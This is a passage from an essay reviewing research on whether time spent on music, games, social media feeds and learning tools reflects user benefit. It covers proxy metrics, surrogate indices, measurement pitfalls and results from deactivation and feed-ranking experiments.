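Across the four tests, the correlation between the two effects is −0.90. This correlation applies only to these four changes and others that work the same way, so it would be a mistake for the company to start minimizing time. Making the app take a minute to load, for example, could reduce time spent without helping users.

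### Building a proxy from past data

The last column of the table is a crude version of the *surrogate index*, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed for outcomes that take years to appear. The method begins with historical data that contain short-term measures, S, background characteristics, X, and the eventual outcome, Y. From these, researchers estimate the expected outcome for each combination:

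μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then run a new experiment, record only the short-term measures, and calculate μ for each participant. In a simple randomized experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the difference between the groups' averages:

E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

If the relationships are linear, this means multiplying each short-term effect by its weight in the historical data and adding the results. Suppose well-being six months later rises by 0.02 for each extra active day a week and by 0.5 as the share of tasks people complete goes from 0 to 100%. A change that adds 0.3 active days a week but lowers completion by 4 percentage points then has a predicted effect on well-being of 0.006 − 0.02 = −0.014, even though it would look like an improvement if judged by active days alone.

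Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in Riverside, California. Using only employment, earnings and welfare receipt from the first six quarters, they produced estimates close to the program's actual effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. The result is encouraging, but the case was favorable because early and later employment are much the same kind of thing, unlike minutes in an app and well-being.

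The method requires random or otherwise unconfounded assignment in the experiment, Prentice's criterion to hold, and short-term measures to predict the outcome in the same way in the historical data as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues show how clickbait violates the last requirement. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases well, but clicks on a misleading one don't. Adding time on the seller's website as a surrogate should reduce the error. They also prove that if no data set contains the treatment, the surrogates and the outcome together, false assumptions can't be detected from the data. So a company that never measures benefit in an experiment can't find out whether its index works.

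Staff at large platforms share these doubts about historical data. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants preferred to learn proxies from past experiments where possible, because people who are active now tend to be active later for reasons unrelated to any product change. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on the music service Pandora, estimates from observational methods were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

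Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a way to learn from such a collection. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *measured* effect in a test and the *true* effect on the long-term goal. It equals

quality = r / √(1 + noise/spread)

Here r is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the goal. Noise is the variance of the measurement error in a test, and spread is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across tests. A proxy can therefore be poor because its true effects are poorly correlated with those on the goal, or because a test can't measure it precisely.

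The best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose a survey of well-being has an r of 0.8 and a noise-to-spread ratio of 15, while task completion has an r of 0.5 and a ratio of 1. Their qualities are 0.20 and 0.35, so task completion is better. In a test with 100 times as many people, noise falls to a hundredth and the qualities become 0.75 and 0.50, so the survey is better.

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the method to 307 tests of a recommendation system. Their best combination of three metrics had a quality of 0.30, against 0.26 for the best single metric. If effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the chance that the effects on the proxy and the goal have the same sign is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π. At a quality of 0.30, this is about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of the wrong calls would involve effects close to zero and so do little harm, but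 60% is disappointing for a proxy that experts built with care.

A collection of small tests can also create a false correlation. In the invented example, heavy users are happier. If chance puts a few more of them in the group with the new version, that group will show more time and more happiness even if the version does nothing. Over many tests, the measured effects on time and benefit will appear correlated. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy that splits each test's participants at random and compares the effect on time in one half with the effect on benefit in the other. This works because the true effects are the same in both halves, while chance imbalances in one half don't carry over to the other.

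When a test measures both the proxy and the goal, a company doesn't have to choose between them. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives a weighted score for Netflix's experiments:

score = a × (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on goal)

The weight a shrinks toward zero as tests get larger, because the goal is then measured precisely enough to be used alone. If a metric's weight is negative, Chou's procedure drops the metric, as it would drop time in the four-test example. Chou also concludes that companies should run many small tests if their proxies are good, and fewer, larger tests if their proxies are poor.

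Past tests of a proxy stop being a reliable guide once staff try to raise the proxy itself. One workshop participant described a platform where activity at seven days had predicted activity at 60 days. A team could raise seven-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would then no longer predict activity at 60 days.

### Faults that recur in studies of use and well-being

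Many studies ask people how long they spend on a product instead of recording it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) found that these estimates rarely reflect logged use accurately. In *Likes and impulsivity*, 71% of participants overestimated their screen time and 17% underestimated it, and the correlation between estimates and logs was 0.56. If those errors were random, a true correlation of 0.20 between use and well-being would appear as 0.11. But the errors may not be random. People who feel bad about their phone use may overestimate it, which would make heavy use look more harmful than it is. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* notes that studies linking more screen time to lower well-being have typically relied on self-reports, while studies using logs more often find little or no correlation.

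Self-reports are sometimes more accurate. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* followed 495 adolescents for three weeks and found no significant difference between their average logged social media use and the average they reported soon afterwards. Logs can also be incomplete. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes a study in which students reported 145 minutes of Facebook a day and logged only 26, but the logging software ran on their computers and missed their phone use.

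Dropout can make a harmful product look good. If the least satisfied users leave, average satisfaction rises even though nobody is happier, just as average use rises when light users leave. Researchers can avoid this by following up everyone they assigned to each version, including people who quit. Short platform tests have a related weakness because, according to Sigerson and colleagues, they include too many very active users and may miss people who don't visit during the test.

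Short tests usually predict the direction of longer-term effects on engagement. Platform tests typically run from three days to three months, and most workshop participants thought it rare for an effect to change sign later. In a review of 200 Netflix tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Some effects do reverse. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year. But all of this evidence compares engagement with later engagement or other business results, not with benefit to users.

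Scales that researchers write for a single study are another weakness, because nobody knows how reliable the answers are or how to compare them with other results. The wording may also build in the conclusion, as Moment's question about time did. Even widely used questionnaires can mislead. Parry and colleagues found that measures of "problematic" media use were even more weakly related to logged use than people's own estimates of their time were.

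Finally, many studies are too small to detect the effects they test for. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. An effect of 0.05, like that of automatic play in the invented example, requires 6,400 answers per group, and an effect of 0.02 requires 40,000. If only one user in 20 answers the survey, the company must send it to 800,000 people per group to get those 40,000 answers. An academic trial with 35 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or more, far larger than one app is likely to produce, so a null result from such a trial is only weak evidence that the app has no effect.

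## Does more music or other entertainment make people better off?

Time spent should reflect benefit for music if it does for anything, because listeners feel most of the benefit as they listen, tire of it slowly and can often do something else at the same time. Studies of well-being support this only weakly. Starting to listen seems to improve people's mood a little, but extra hours make hardly any measurable difference.

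### Listening at all, and listening for longer

Johannes, Dienlin and colleagues (2022), in *No effect of different types of media on well-being*, analyzed six weekly surveys of 2,159 people, a representative sample of the UK population aged 16 and over, during the first national lockdown in April and May 2020. Participants reported their use of music, television, films, video games, books, magazines and audiobooks, as well as how satisfied they were with their lives and how happy and anxious they felt. The researchers estimated the effect of using a medium at all separately from the effect of using it for longer. Most earlier research had treated going from zero minutes of use to one as equivalent to going from 100 to 101.

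People who listened to music felt somewhat worse than people who didn't. But when someone went from a week without music to a week with it, they felt slightly better by the end of the second week. Perhaps people who are generally less happy are more likely to listen to music. People also felt slightly better when they listened for an hour more than usual, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect or a small harm.

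Watching some television rather than none, for example, raised affect by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Each hour beyond a person's usual amount lowered affect by only hundredths of a point, and the true effect may be zero. Life satisfaction hardly changed with any of the seven media.

These results are observational, and someone who starts watching television again may have had other reasons to feel better that week. If the pattern is right, minutes are a poor proxy for benefit, because everyone in a streaming service's usage log has already started listening, and the log mostly records differences in duration, which barely matter.

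A smaller study found more favorable results for music. Krause, Dimmock and colleagues (2021), in *Music Listening Predicted Improved Life Satisfaction in University Students*, sent 127 Australian students six surveys, two weeks apart, early in the pandemic. Students rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 100 and how often they used each medium on a five-step scale from 1 (never) to 5 (at least once a day). When they listened to music one step more often than usual, their life satisfaction was 2.97 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 5.71). When they watched television, films or streamed videos one step more often than usual, it was 2.53 points lower (−4.83 to −0.24). Students who generally listened to more music were no more satisfied than those who listened to less.

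This study measured how often students listened to music, so a student who went from one hour a day to five would have given the same answer both times. The average for music was already 4.2 out of 5, which left little room for an increase. Lockdown may also explain part of the result. By the second survey, life satisfaction had fallen by about 11 points and students were watching more video. Krause and colleagues add that people may play more music because they already feel good about life.

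### Stress, mood and listening logs

Music might affect people for only a few hours, in which case weekly surveys would miss much of the benefit. Linnemann, Wenzel and colleagues (2017), in *Music Listening and Stress in Daily Life*, asked 60 students to rate their stress from 0 to 4 six times a day for about a week, while an app logged the songs they played. When students said they had listened since the last prompt, their stress averaged 1.09, compared with 1.19 when they said they had not. But in the app's data, stress averaged 1.13 with music and 1.10 without, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

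The students may have misremembered their listening, but the app's log was also incomplete. On 287 occasions, students reported music that the app had not registered, possibly because they had listened on something else. The app therefore counted some periods with music as silent, which could hide a real difference.

Longer listening went with lower stress on both measures. By the app's count, estimated stress was 1.19 when students had listened for under five minutes and 1.03 after an hour. This supports using minutes as a proxy for benefit better than either lockdown study does. But a student sitting an exam can't play music for an hour, so a calm afternoon may have made the long session possible.

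More detailed data now exist. For *Mood Music* (2025), Jones, Di Cara and colleagues collected 7,520 mood reports from 171 students at the University of Bristol, four times a day for two weeks, and obtained Spotify histories for 163 of them. *The Mood Music study* (2025), a master's thesis on the same data, judged them suitable for testing cause and effect but left that test to later research. That research will have to account for the fact that people use music to match their mood as well as to change it, as Di Cara told the University of Bristol. An evening of sad songs could mean that someone is feeling worse or that they are getting over something.

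Asking people questions while they listen has its own problems. McFerran, Krause and Osborne (2025), in *Exploring the feasibility of collecting music and wellbeing data*, used an app that sent 16 students questions when they started playing music, and again after 5 and 20 minutes. Some students had no goal to report because the music was only in the background while they showered. Others listened for longer than usual because the study required it. Between the 5- and 20-minute surveys, well-being rose more among the four students who had started the study with low well-being, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. But students answered the 20-minute survey in only 47 of the 263 listening episodes, and students whom the music wasn't helping may have switched it off by then.

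According to Popular Science's *Spotify wants to understand your body on music*, Spotify found that listening improved the moods of 426 volunteers, who wore a sensor on their palm whenever they tuned in over 40 days. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much their moods would have improved anyway, for example from sitting down to rest.

### Video games: better logs, similar results

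The evidence on playing time is stronger than the evidence on listening time because several game publishers have given researchers their logs. In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021) combined logs from two games with a survey and found that people who played more felt slightly better. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks to test whether a person who played more than usual in one two-week period felt different in the next.

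They also asked why people played. Intrinsic motivation means playing because one wants to, and extrinsic motivation means playing because one feels pressured or compelled to. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-unit increase in each, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Increase | Affect (13-point scale) | Life satisfaction (11-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more hour of play a day | +0.03 (−0.09 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
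| One point more intrinsic motivation | +0.10 (−0.01 to 0.18) | +0.18 (0.08 to 0.32) |
| One point more extrinsic motivation | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.04) | −0.11 (−0.28 to 0.05) |

Vuorre and colleagues calculate that an average player would need to play about ten more hours a day to notice a change in mood. Motivation mattered more than hours, but its effects were also modest. A one-point change in intrinsic motivation changed mood by less than people can notice, and a typical player's motivation score varied by only about a third of a point during the study.

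The study's main weakness is its sample. For each game, at most 3% of invited players responded, and many of those later dropped out. Extra play appeared beneficial when the researchers assumed that the dropouts felt worse than their statistical model predicted, but harmful when they assumed that the dropouts felt better.

Logs from a single game also miss whatever else a person plays. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) used logs covering 150 Nintendo games for 703 US adults. Playing time did not predict well-being over any period from one hour to one year. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect, partly because just over half of the players had not opened any of these games in the previous two weeks.

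The players' own judgments were more informative. Ballou and colleagues asked players how much gaming supported or interfered with areas such as work, social life and daily routines. Each extra point on this seven-point scale was associated with about 0.24 points more well-being on a five-point scale, regardless of how much the person played. This suggests that a short survey is more useful than measuring playtime, although people who already feel low may judge their gaming more harshly.

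In all of these studies, players chose their own hours. During shortages in Japan between 2020 and 2022, retailers used lotteries to decide who could buy a Nintendo Switch or a PlayStation 5, which created something closer to an experiment. Egami, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 8,192 people who had entered the lotteries for *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (2024). Winning a Switch lottery reduced psychological distress by about 0.2 standard deviations. Winning a PlayStation lottery reduced it by about 0.1 and raised life satisfaction by about 0.2. Winners also played about half an hour more a day.

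If the extra playing time explains the whole gain, another hour a day reduces distress by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is a big assumption, since winners also got a scarce console, new games and perhaps something to do with their families. Egami and colleagues prefer their estimates of the effect of owning a console. They also found smaller benefits when people played for more than three hours a day. Their results don't necessarily conflict with those of Vuorre and colleagues, because getting a console during a pandemic can help someone even if another hour on a game they already own doesn't.

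The length of a gaming session may be a poor guide even to whether the session itself was good, though companies often assume that people who stay or come back enjoyed themselves. Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026), in *All BANG, little buck*, tested that assumption in two studies. One used 102,000 sessions by about 9,000 players of PowerWash Simulator, a game about cleaning things, and linked the players' answers to questions during the game with what they did next. The researchers measured whether play satisfied psychological needs such as feeling free and competent. In both studies, more satisfying play went with better subjective states but had little or no relation to how long people played or how soon they returned.

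### What Spotify's experiments measured

Unlike the well-being studies, Spotify's experiments use random assignment on a huge scale, but they measure only how people use the service. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-week trial in 2019 with 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, an algorithm chose the podcasts using each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country.

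Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.90%, from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 users. The increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. People who would have listened with or without personalization had slightly fewer streams with it.

Personalization also changed the variety of what people heard. Among users who played at least one podcast, it lowered the diversity of categories each person played by 11.51% and increased differences between users by 5.96%. With personalization, one listener might hear only true crime and another only business, whereas recommendations of popular podcasts might have led both to sample the same mixture. The effects shrank quickly after the trial, and some disappeared.

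Nobody asked the listeners whether they were glad they had found these podcasts. Less variety isn't necessarily worse for someone who has found the one subject they love, but it may be worse for Spotify. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) studied the listening histories of more than 100 million users. Among people who played similar numbers of songs, those with diverse tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service. Users who became more diverse over time tended to do so by relying less on algorithms and choosing more music themselves.

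If variety causes people to stay, a recommender that increases streams by narrowing what people hear could reduce retention, so one measure of engagement would rise while another fell. But the link between variety and retention is a correlation, and it may arise because people who love music both explore more and keep their subscriptions. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of streaming histories, found that recommendations by algorithms and by human editors could shift diversity in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener.

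Spotify has since found a way to optimize recommendations over a longer period. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, noticed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. Their system therefore combines a prediction of whether a person will play a recommended show now with a prediction of how strong a habit they will form with it over the next 60 days. In one A/B test, this increased affected users' listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days.

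It is harder for a show to keep someone returning for two months than to get one click, so measuring repeated listening should filter out a good deal of clickbait. Maystre and colleagues call their goal "long-term user satisfaction", but they measure repeated listening. A weekly science program and a daily show that leaves its listeners anxious could score equally well.

### When listening time could still be a fair guide

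A flat fee probably helps people find music that suits them better. Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018), in *Changing Their Tune*, compared people who took up Spotify with similar listeners who did not. Between six months and a year later, the new users were playing 49% more music across all their devices and programs, by a wider range of artists. They played a typical newly discovered song less often than before but their favorite discoveries more often, which suggests a better match with their tastes.

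Listeners get some value from the extra plays, but less than the play count suggests. Someone who values a song at 50 cents won't buy it for a dollar, but will play it when it costs nothing extra. A flat fee also gives the company less reason to prolong sessions for their own sake, though this doesn't apply to Spotify's free plan because it carries advertising.

People give up less by listening to music in the background, because they can cook or work at the same time. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, this means a low outside option, W. The moreish product in the earlier example gave no benefit when W was 1. If W is 0.1, the same ten-item session is worth 9, and the five unwanted items reduce the benefit by only 0.5 in total. But people may also value background music less. If each wanted song is worth 0.3 instead of 2, the benefit drops to 0.5, although the session is just as long.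 Long sessions are therefore less likely to leave background listeners worse off, but their length is no better a measure of benefit.

Music probably also creates less of an urge to continue than short videos do, since listeners don't have to watch a screen and most people can stop halfway through a song. Very few Spotify users in the Moment survey were unhappy with their time on it. A music app that added a feed of short videos would lose some of this advantage. Podcasts already require more attention than a familiar album.

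Listening time may also be a poor measure of benefit for people who are already unwell. McFerran and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people with poor mental health listened to music hoping to feel better but felt worse, because it kept them dwelling on their problems. In a usage log, their long evenings of listening would look the same as a satisfied fan's. A company that targeted listening time could also increase it by continuing to play music after an album ended, even if the listener had fallen asleep.

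## Do news and social feeds that hold attention serve their readers?

People play music mainly to enjoy it, but they read the news partly to find out what is going on. Someone who spends 40 minutes reading about a war may enjoy none of it and end up in a worse mood, but better informed. A feed can therefore serve its readers by giving them enjoyment, informing them or improving their well-being. Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) show that one of these benefits can rise while another falls.

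Many of the experiments also measure *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political side than toward the other. Less of it may be good for a country, but a reader can dislike the other party and still be content, so polarization doesn't measure user benefit.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, studied people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They felt slightly better and became less polarized, but knew less about the news. They spent less time online and more time with family and friends, though also more time watching television alone.

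Two of the researchers then helped to lead a much larger trial with Meta before the 2020 US presidential election. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results, and *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on users' moods. The trial had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay off for one, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks. The table gives the estimated effects of staying off completely, in standard deviations.

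| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional state | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Overall knowledge | −0.033 | about +0.01 |
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 | −0.030 |

Three of these effects, the emotional gain from leaving Facebook and both falls in participation, remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. People who left posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, but they were about as likely to vote.

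Leaving Facebook or Instagram produced a small emotional gain, measured by how often people said they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Allcott and colleagues compare this gain with the average effect in a review of 419 trials of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy. The effect of leaving Facebook was 22% of that average, and the effect of leaving Instagram was 15%.

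Facebook seems to have informed its users but also misled some of them, so the result for overall knowledge combines two effects of leaving that partly cancel out. People who left became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations, a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everyone else. For example, they were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. But they may also have become better at rejecting misinformation. Fewer of them believed that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, although the overall gain on such questions, 0.042, was not significant after the correction for multiple tests.

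A French trial during the 2022 presidential election found a similar trade-off. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) offered about half of 2,246 Facebook users €80 to deactivate their accounts. Those asked only to deactivate ended up with well-being 0.05 standard deviations higher and knowledge of political news 0.07 lower, but they knew as much as before about sports and entertainment. The effects of fully leaving Facebook may be larger, since only about 38% of this group said midway through that they had not checked their feed at all.

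Arceneaux and colleagues combined their results with those of earlier trials and found that leaving Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, lowered political knowledge by 0.09 and had no overall effect on polarization. They suggest that Facebook informs people who don't look for news themselves, because their friends post about it. They also sent some participants messages encouraging them to look for accurate information, but any gain in knowledge had disappeared by the final survey.

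The effect of leaving a social platform depends on what people do instead. In the 2020 trial, leaving Facebook reduced its use by 37 minutes a day but total time on phone apps by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. These results therefore mostly compare Facebook and Instagram with rival apps, and provide little evidence about the value of time away from the phone. In a trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide became more polarized toward other ethnic groups, possibly because they missed those groups' expressions of regret online and talked mostly to members of their own.

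In the 2020 deactivation trial, Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between heavy and light users in how much they gained from leaving. If every additional minute did the same harm, heavy users should have gained more. This evidence is indirect, because deactivation trials don't measure the value of an extra minute. When the researchers analyzed the same data without random assignment, by comparing different users or following the same users over time, their estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

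### What ranking by engagement selects

Deactivation experiments can't show whether the problem lies in social media generally or in the posts that an algorithm chooses. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with those that a reverse-chronological feed would have shown. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

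For political content, then, engagement was a poor predictor even of whether people wanted a particular tweet, which ought to be the easiest of the three benefits for it to predict. This is partly because people respond to posts for many reasons, including to argue with them. Milli and colleagues also explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. A feed that readers like better could therefore narrow their view of the news.

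Changing the order of a feed has affected what people see more than it has affected their attitudes. During the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one and detected no effect on polarization or other political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another trial from the same collaboration with Meta, in which 23,377 Facebook users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. They saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other side, but the researchers found no change in any of the eight attitudes they measured.

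Such results don't show that ranking is harmless. Only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was about politics, and during the presidential campaign they also encountered political arguments almost everywhere else. Reordering a few posts for some users may not be enough to change views they have held for years.

A more recent experiment on X did find an effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users to either a chronological feed or the platform's ranked feed for seven weeks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarizes the results: people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they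 had found through the ranked feed. Neither switch changed affective polarization. The ranked feed also favored political activists over traditional news outlets, so the greater engagement did not mean that people were getting more professional reporting.

### Five alternatives to the usual feed

Researchers outside a platform can use a browser extension to rearrange its feed and test rankings that the company doesn't offer. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did this on X, moving hostile political posts down for ten days. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that their participants' feelings toward the two parties moved closer together by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

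Stray and colleagues used the same technique in a longer trial on Facebook, X and Reddit. Their 9,386 participants used either the platforms' default rankings or one of five alternatives, over six months that included the US presidential election of 2024. The extension sent the top posts in each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The control group's posts took the same route, with the same delay, but came back unchanged. The alternatives were:

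- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats.
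- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of what a person saw in a day.

The next table compares each alternative with the default rankings. The first four columns of results are in standard deviations, and the last two are in minutes a day. "Experiences" combines answers about whether people had recently felt a meaningful connection on the platforms, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world. A negative number in that column means worse experiences. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

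| Algorithm | Polarization | Experiences | Well-being | News knowledge | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | +0.041 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.028 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | −0.019 | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.019 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
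| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.089 | −0.38* | +0.19 |

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, which averaged about 40 points out of 100, shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, but the 1.5-point change is not significant at the 5% level on its own. They found no significant effects on empathy between the parties or support for political violence.

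Well-being did not change either. The pooled estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to +0.03, so it is unlikely that these algorithms improved well-being by as much as leaving Facebook did in 2020. Surveys that the extension placed in people's feeds also found no significant difference in whether they said reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. People did report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

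*Add News* comes closest here to directly testing whether a feed can inform people. Its intervention reduced polarization but did not improve knowledge, whereas people who lost Facebook in the deactivation trials knew less about the news. This difference may have arisen because the algorithm in *Add News* chose stories similar to what each person already saw, so a sports fan may have received more sports. The knowledge test also asked about only five political headlines in each survey, which most people could also have seen elsewhere. People reported worse experiences with the added news, probably because news is often unpleasant.

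The effects on time are harder to interpret. Stray and colleagues report that the five algorithms together increased time spent by 0.32 minutes a day on X but reduced it by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. These figures are almost identical to their estimates for the two bridging algorithms alone. They are unlikely to be averages across all five, because *Diverse Approval* substantially reduced time on X, so the results for individual algorithms are safer to use.

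Those results show that more time spent can accompany different outcomes for users. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* increased time on X by about 16% and reduced polarization, without significantly changing people's experiences. *Challenging Stereotypes* increased time on X by about 12%, but people reported worse experiences across the three platforms. Neither had a detectable effect on well-being. X's default ranking evidently doesn't maximize time spent, so a company could sometimes make its feed less hostile and also increase the time people spend on it.

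All these effects might be larger if a platform adopted the algorithms for everyone. The extension worked only on computers, where participants averaged about three minutes a day on X, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Writers and politicians might also post differently if every reader's feed favored less hostile posts. On the other hand, only 3,739 participants answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely, but those who remained may differ from typical users.

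### Ranking by quality and surveys

Platforms can also keep ranking by engagement but give some weight to other signals, such as quality ratings and survey answers. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from their workshop that these signals have "much unrealized potential" and can improve results for both platforms and society.

The benefit to the platform may take a long time to appear. Facebook's quality filters and more selective notifications both reduced use at first but increased it in the long run. A likely explanation is that a poor post can get a click today but make someone slightly less inclined to return, and these small losses add up.

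Better retention still doesn't prove that readers benefit. Facebook kept many of its users for years, yet people felt slightly better when they left. Retention may show that readers haven't lost patience with a feed, but it can't show whether they are learning anything true.

Each signal also suits a different benefit. Surveys about individual posts can show what people enjoy or approve of, but not whether a post is accurate. Outside ratings of news sources, like those behind *Add News*, are a better guide to accuracy, but readers may not like the result. Neither signal measures well-being, which requires separate surveys in randomized trials. Cunningham and colleagues add that enough good data is hard to collect and that the trade-offs between signals are complex. A platform that combines the signals into one score must decide how much enjoyment to give up for accuracy, a choice that experiments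 can't settle.

### Valuing a feed that doesn't make you happier

Happiness may be the wrong test for news. People may want to know about a war or a corrupt minister even though it upsets them, just as they may want an honest diagnosis from a doctor. Someone who accepts a mood 0.06 standard deviations lower in order to follow an election and argue about it with friends may not be making a mistake. Leaving Facebook made people less informed and less politically active, and many would count both as losses.

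The trials also leave out the people who value these platforms most, since everyone in them had to be willing to leave for the payment offered. In the 2020 trial, Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% took part. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in politics, education and several other respects, but they could not correct for characteristics they hadn't measured. A person who runs a support group on Facebook, for example, might lose far more by leaving than the average participant did.

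This reply is weaker when people change their minds after a break. In the 2018 trial, Allcott and colleagues found that people who had left Facebook valued it less afterwards and continued to use it less. In 2020, use also stayed lower after the payments ended. People who had left Facebook for six weeks spent 23% less time on it than the control group, and those who had left Instagram spent 15% less. Some of the earlier use may have been habit, or people may have overestimated how much they would miss the platforms. But most of the use returned, so the break did not persuade the typical user that the product was worthless.

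A small average effect can also hide larger effects on some people. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. That fits a common worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and with enough subgroups one will often stand out by chance. Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger adults.

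Small effects on well-being are hard for a company to detect when it adjusts its feed. Suppose a new feature changes well-being by a twentieth as much as leaving Facebook did, or 0.003 standard deviations. By the earlier rule of thumb, a trial would need about 1.8 million survey answers in each group to detect this reliably. A trial could detect a change in time spent with far fewer people and no survey. Even a company that cares about its readers' well-being will therefore find it much easier to see when a change reduces time spent than when it makes people feel worse.

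## Does more time with a learning tool mean more learning?

Learning is easier to measure than the effect of a news feed on someone's mood, because a teacher can take the tool away and test what the student can do alone. Unaided performance is the natural outcome to judge a learning tool by, since most people use one so that they can later manage without it.

Practice takes time, so a student who practices more with a learning tool should usually learn more. But a tool that removes the effort from practice can attract heavier use while teaching less. An hour-long session could come from either kind of use, and both are common. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and technology subjects, 54% of whom used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% as a shortcut to answers.

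### Better practice scores, worse exam scores

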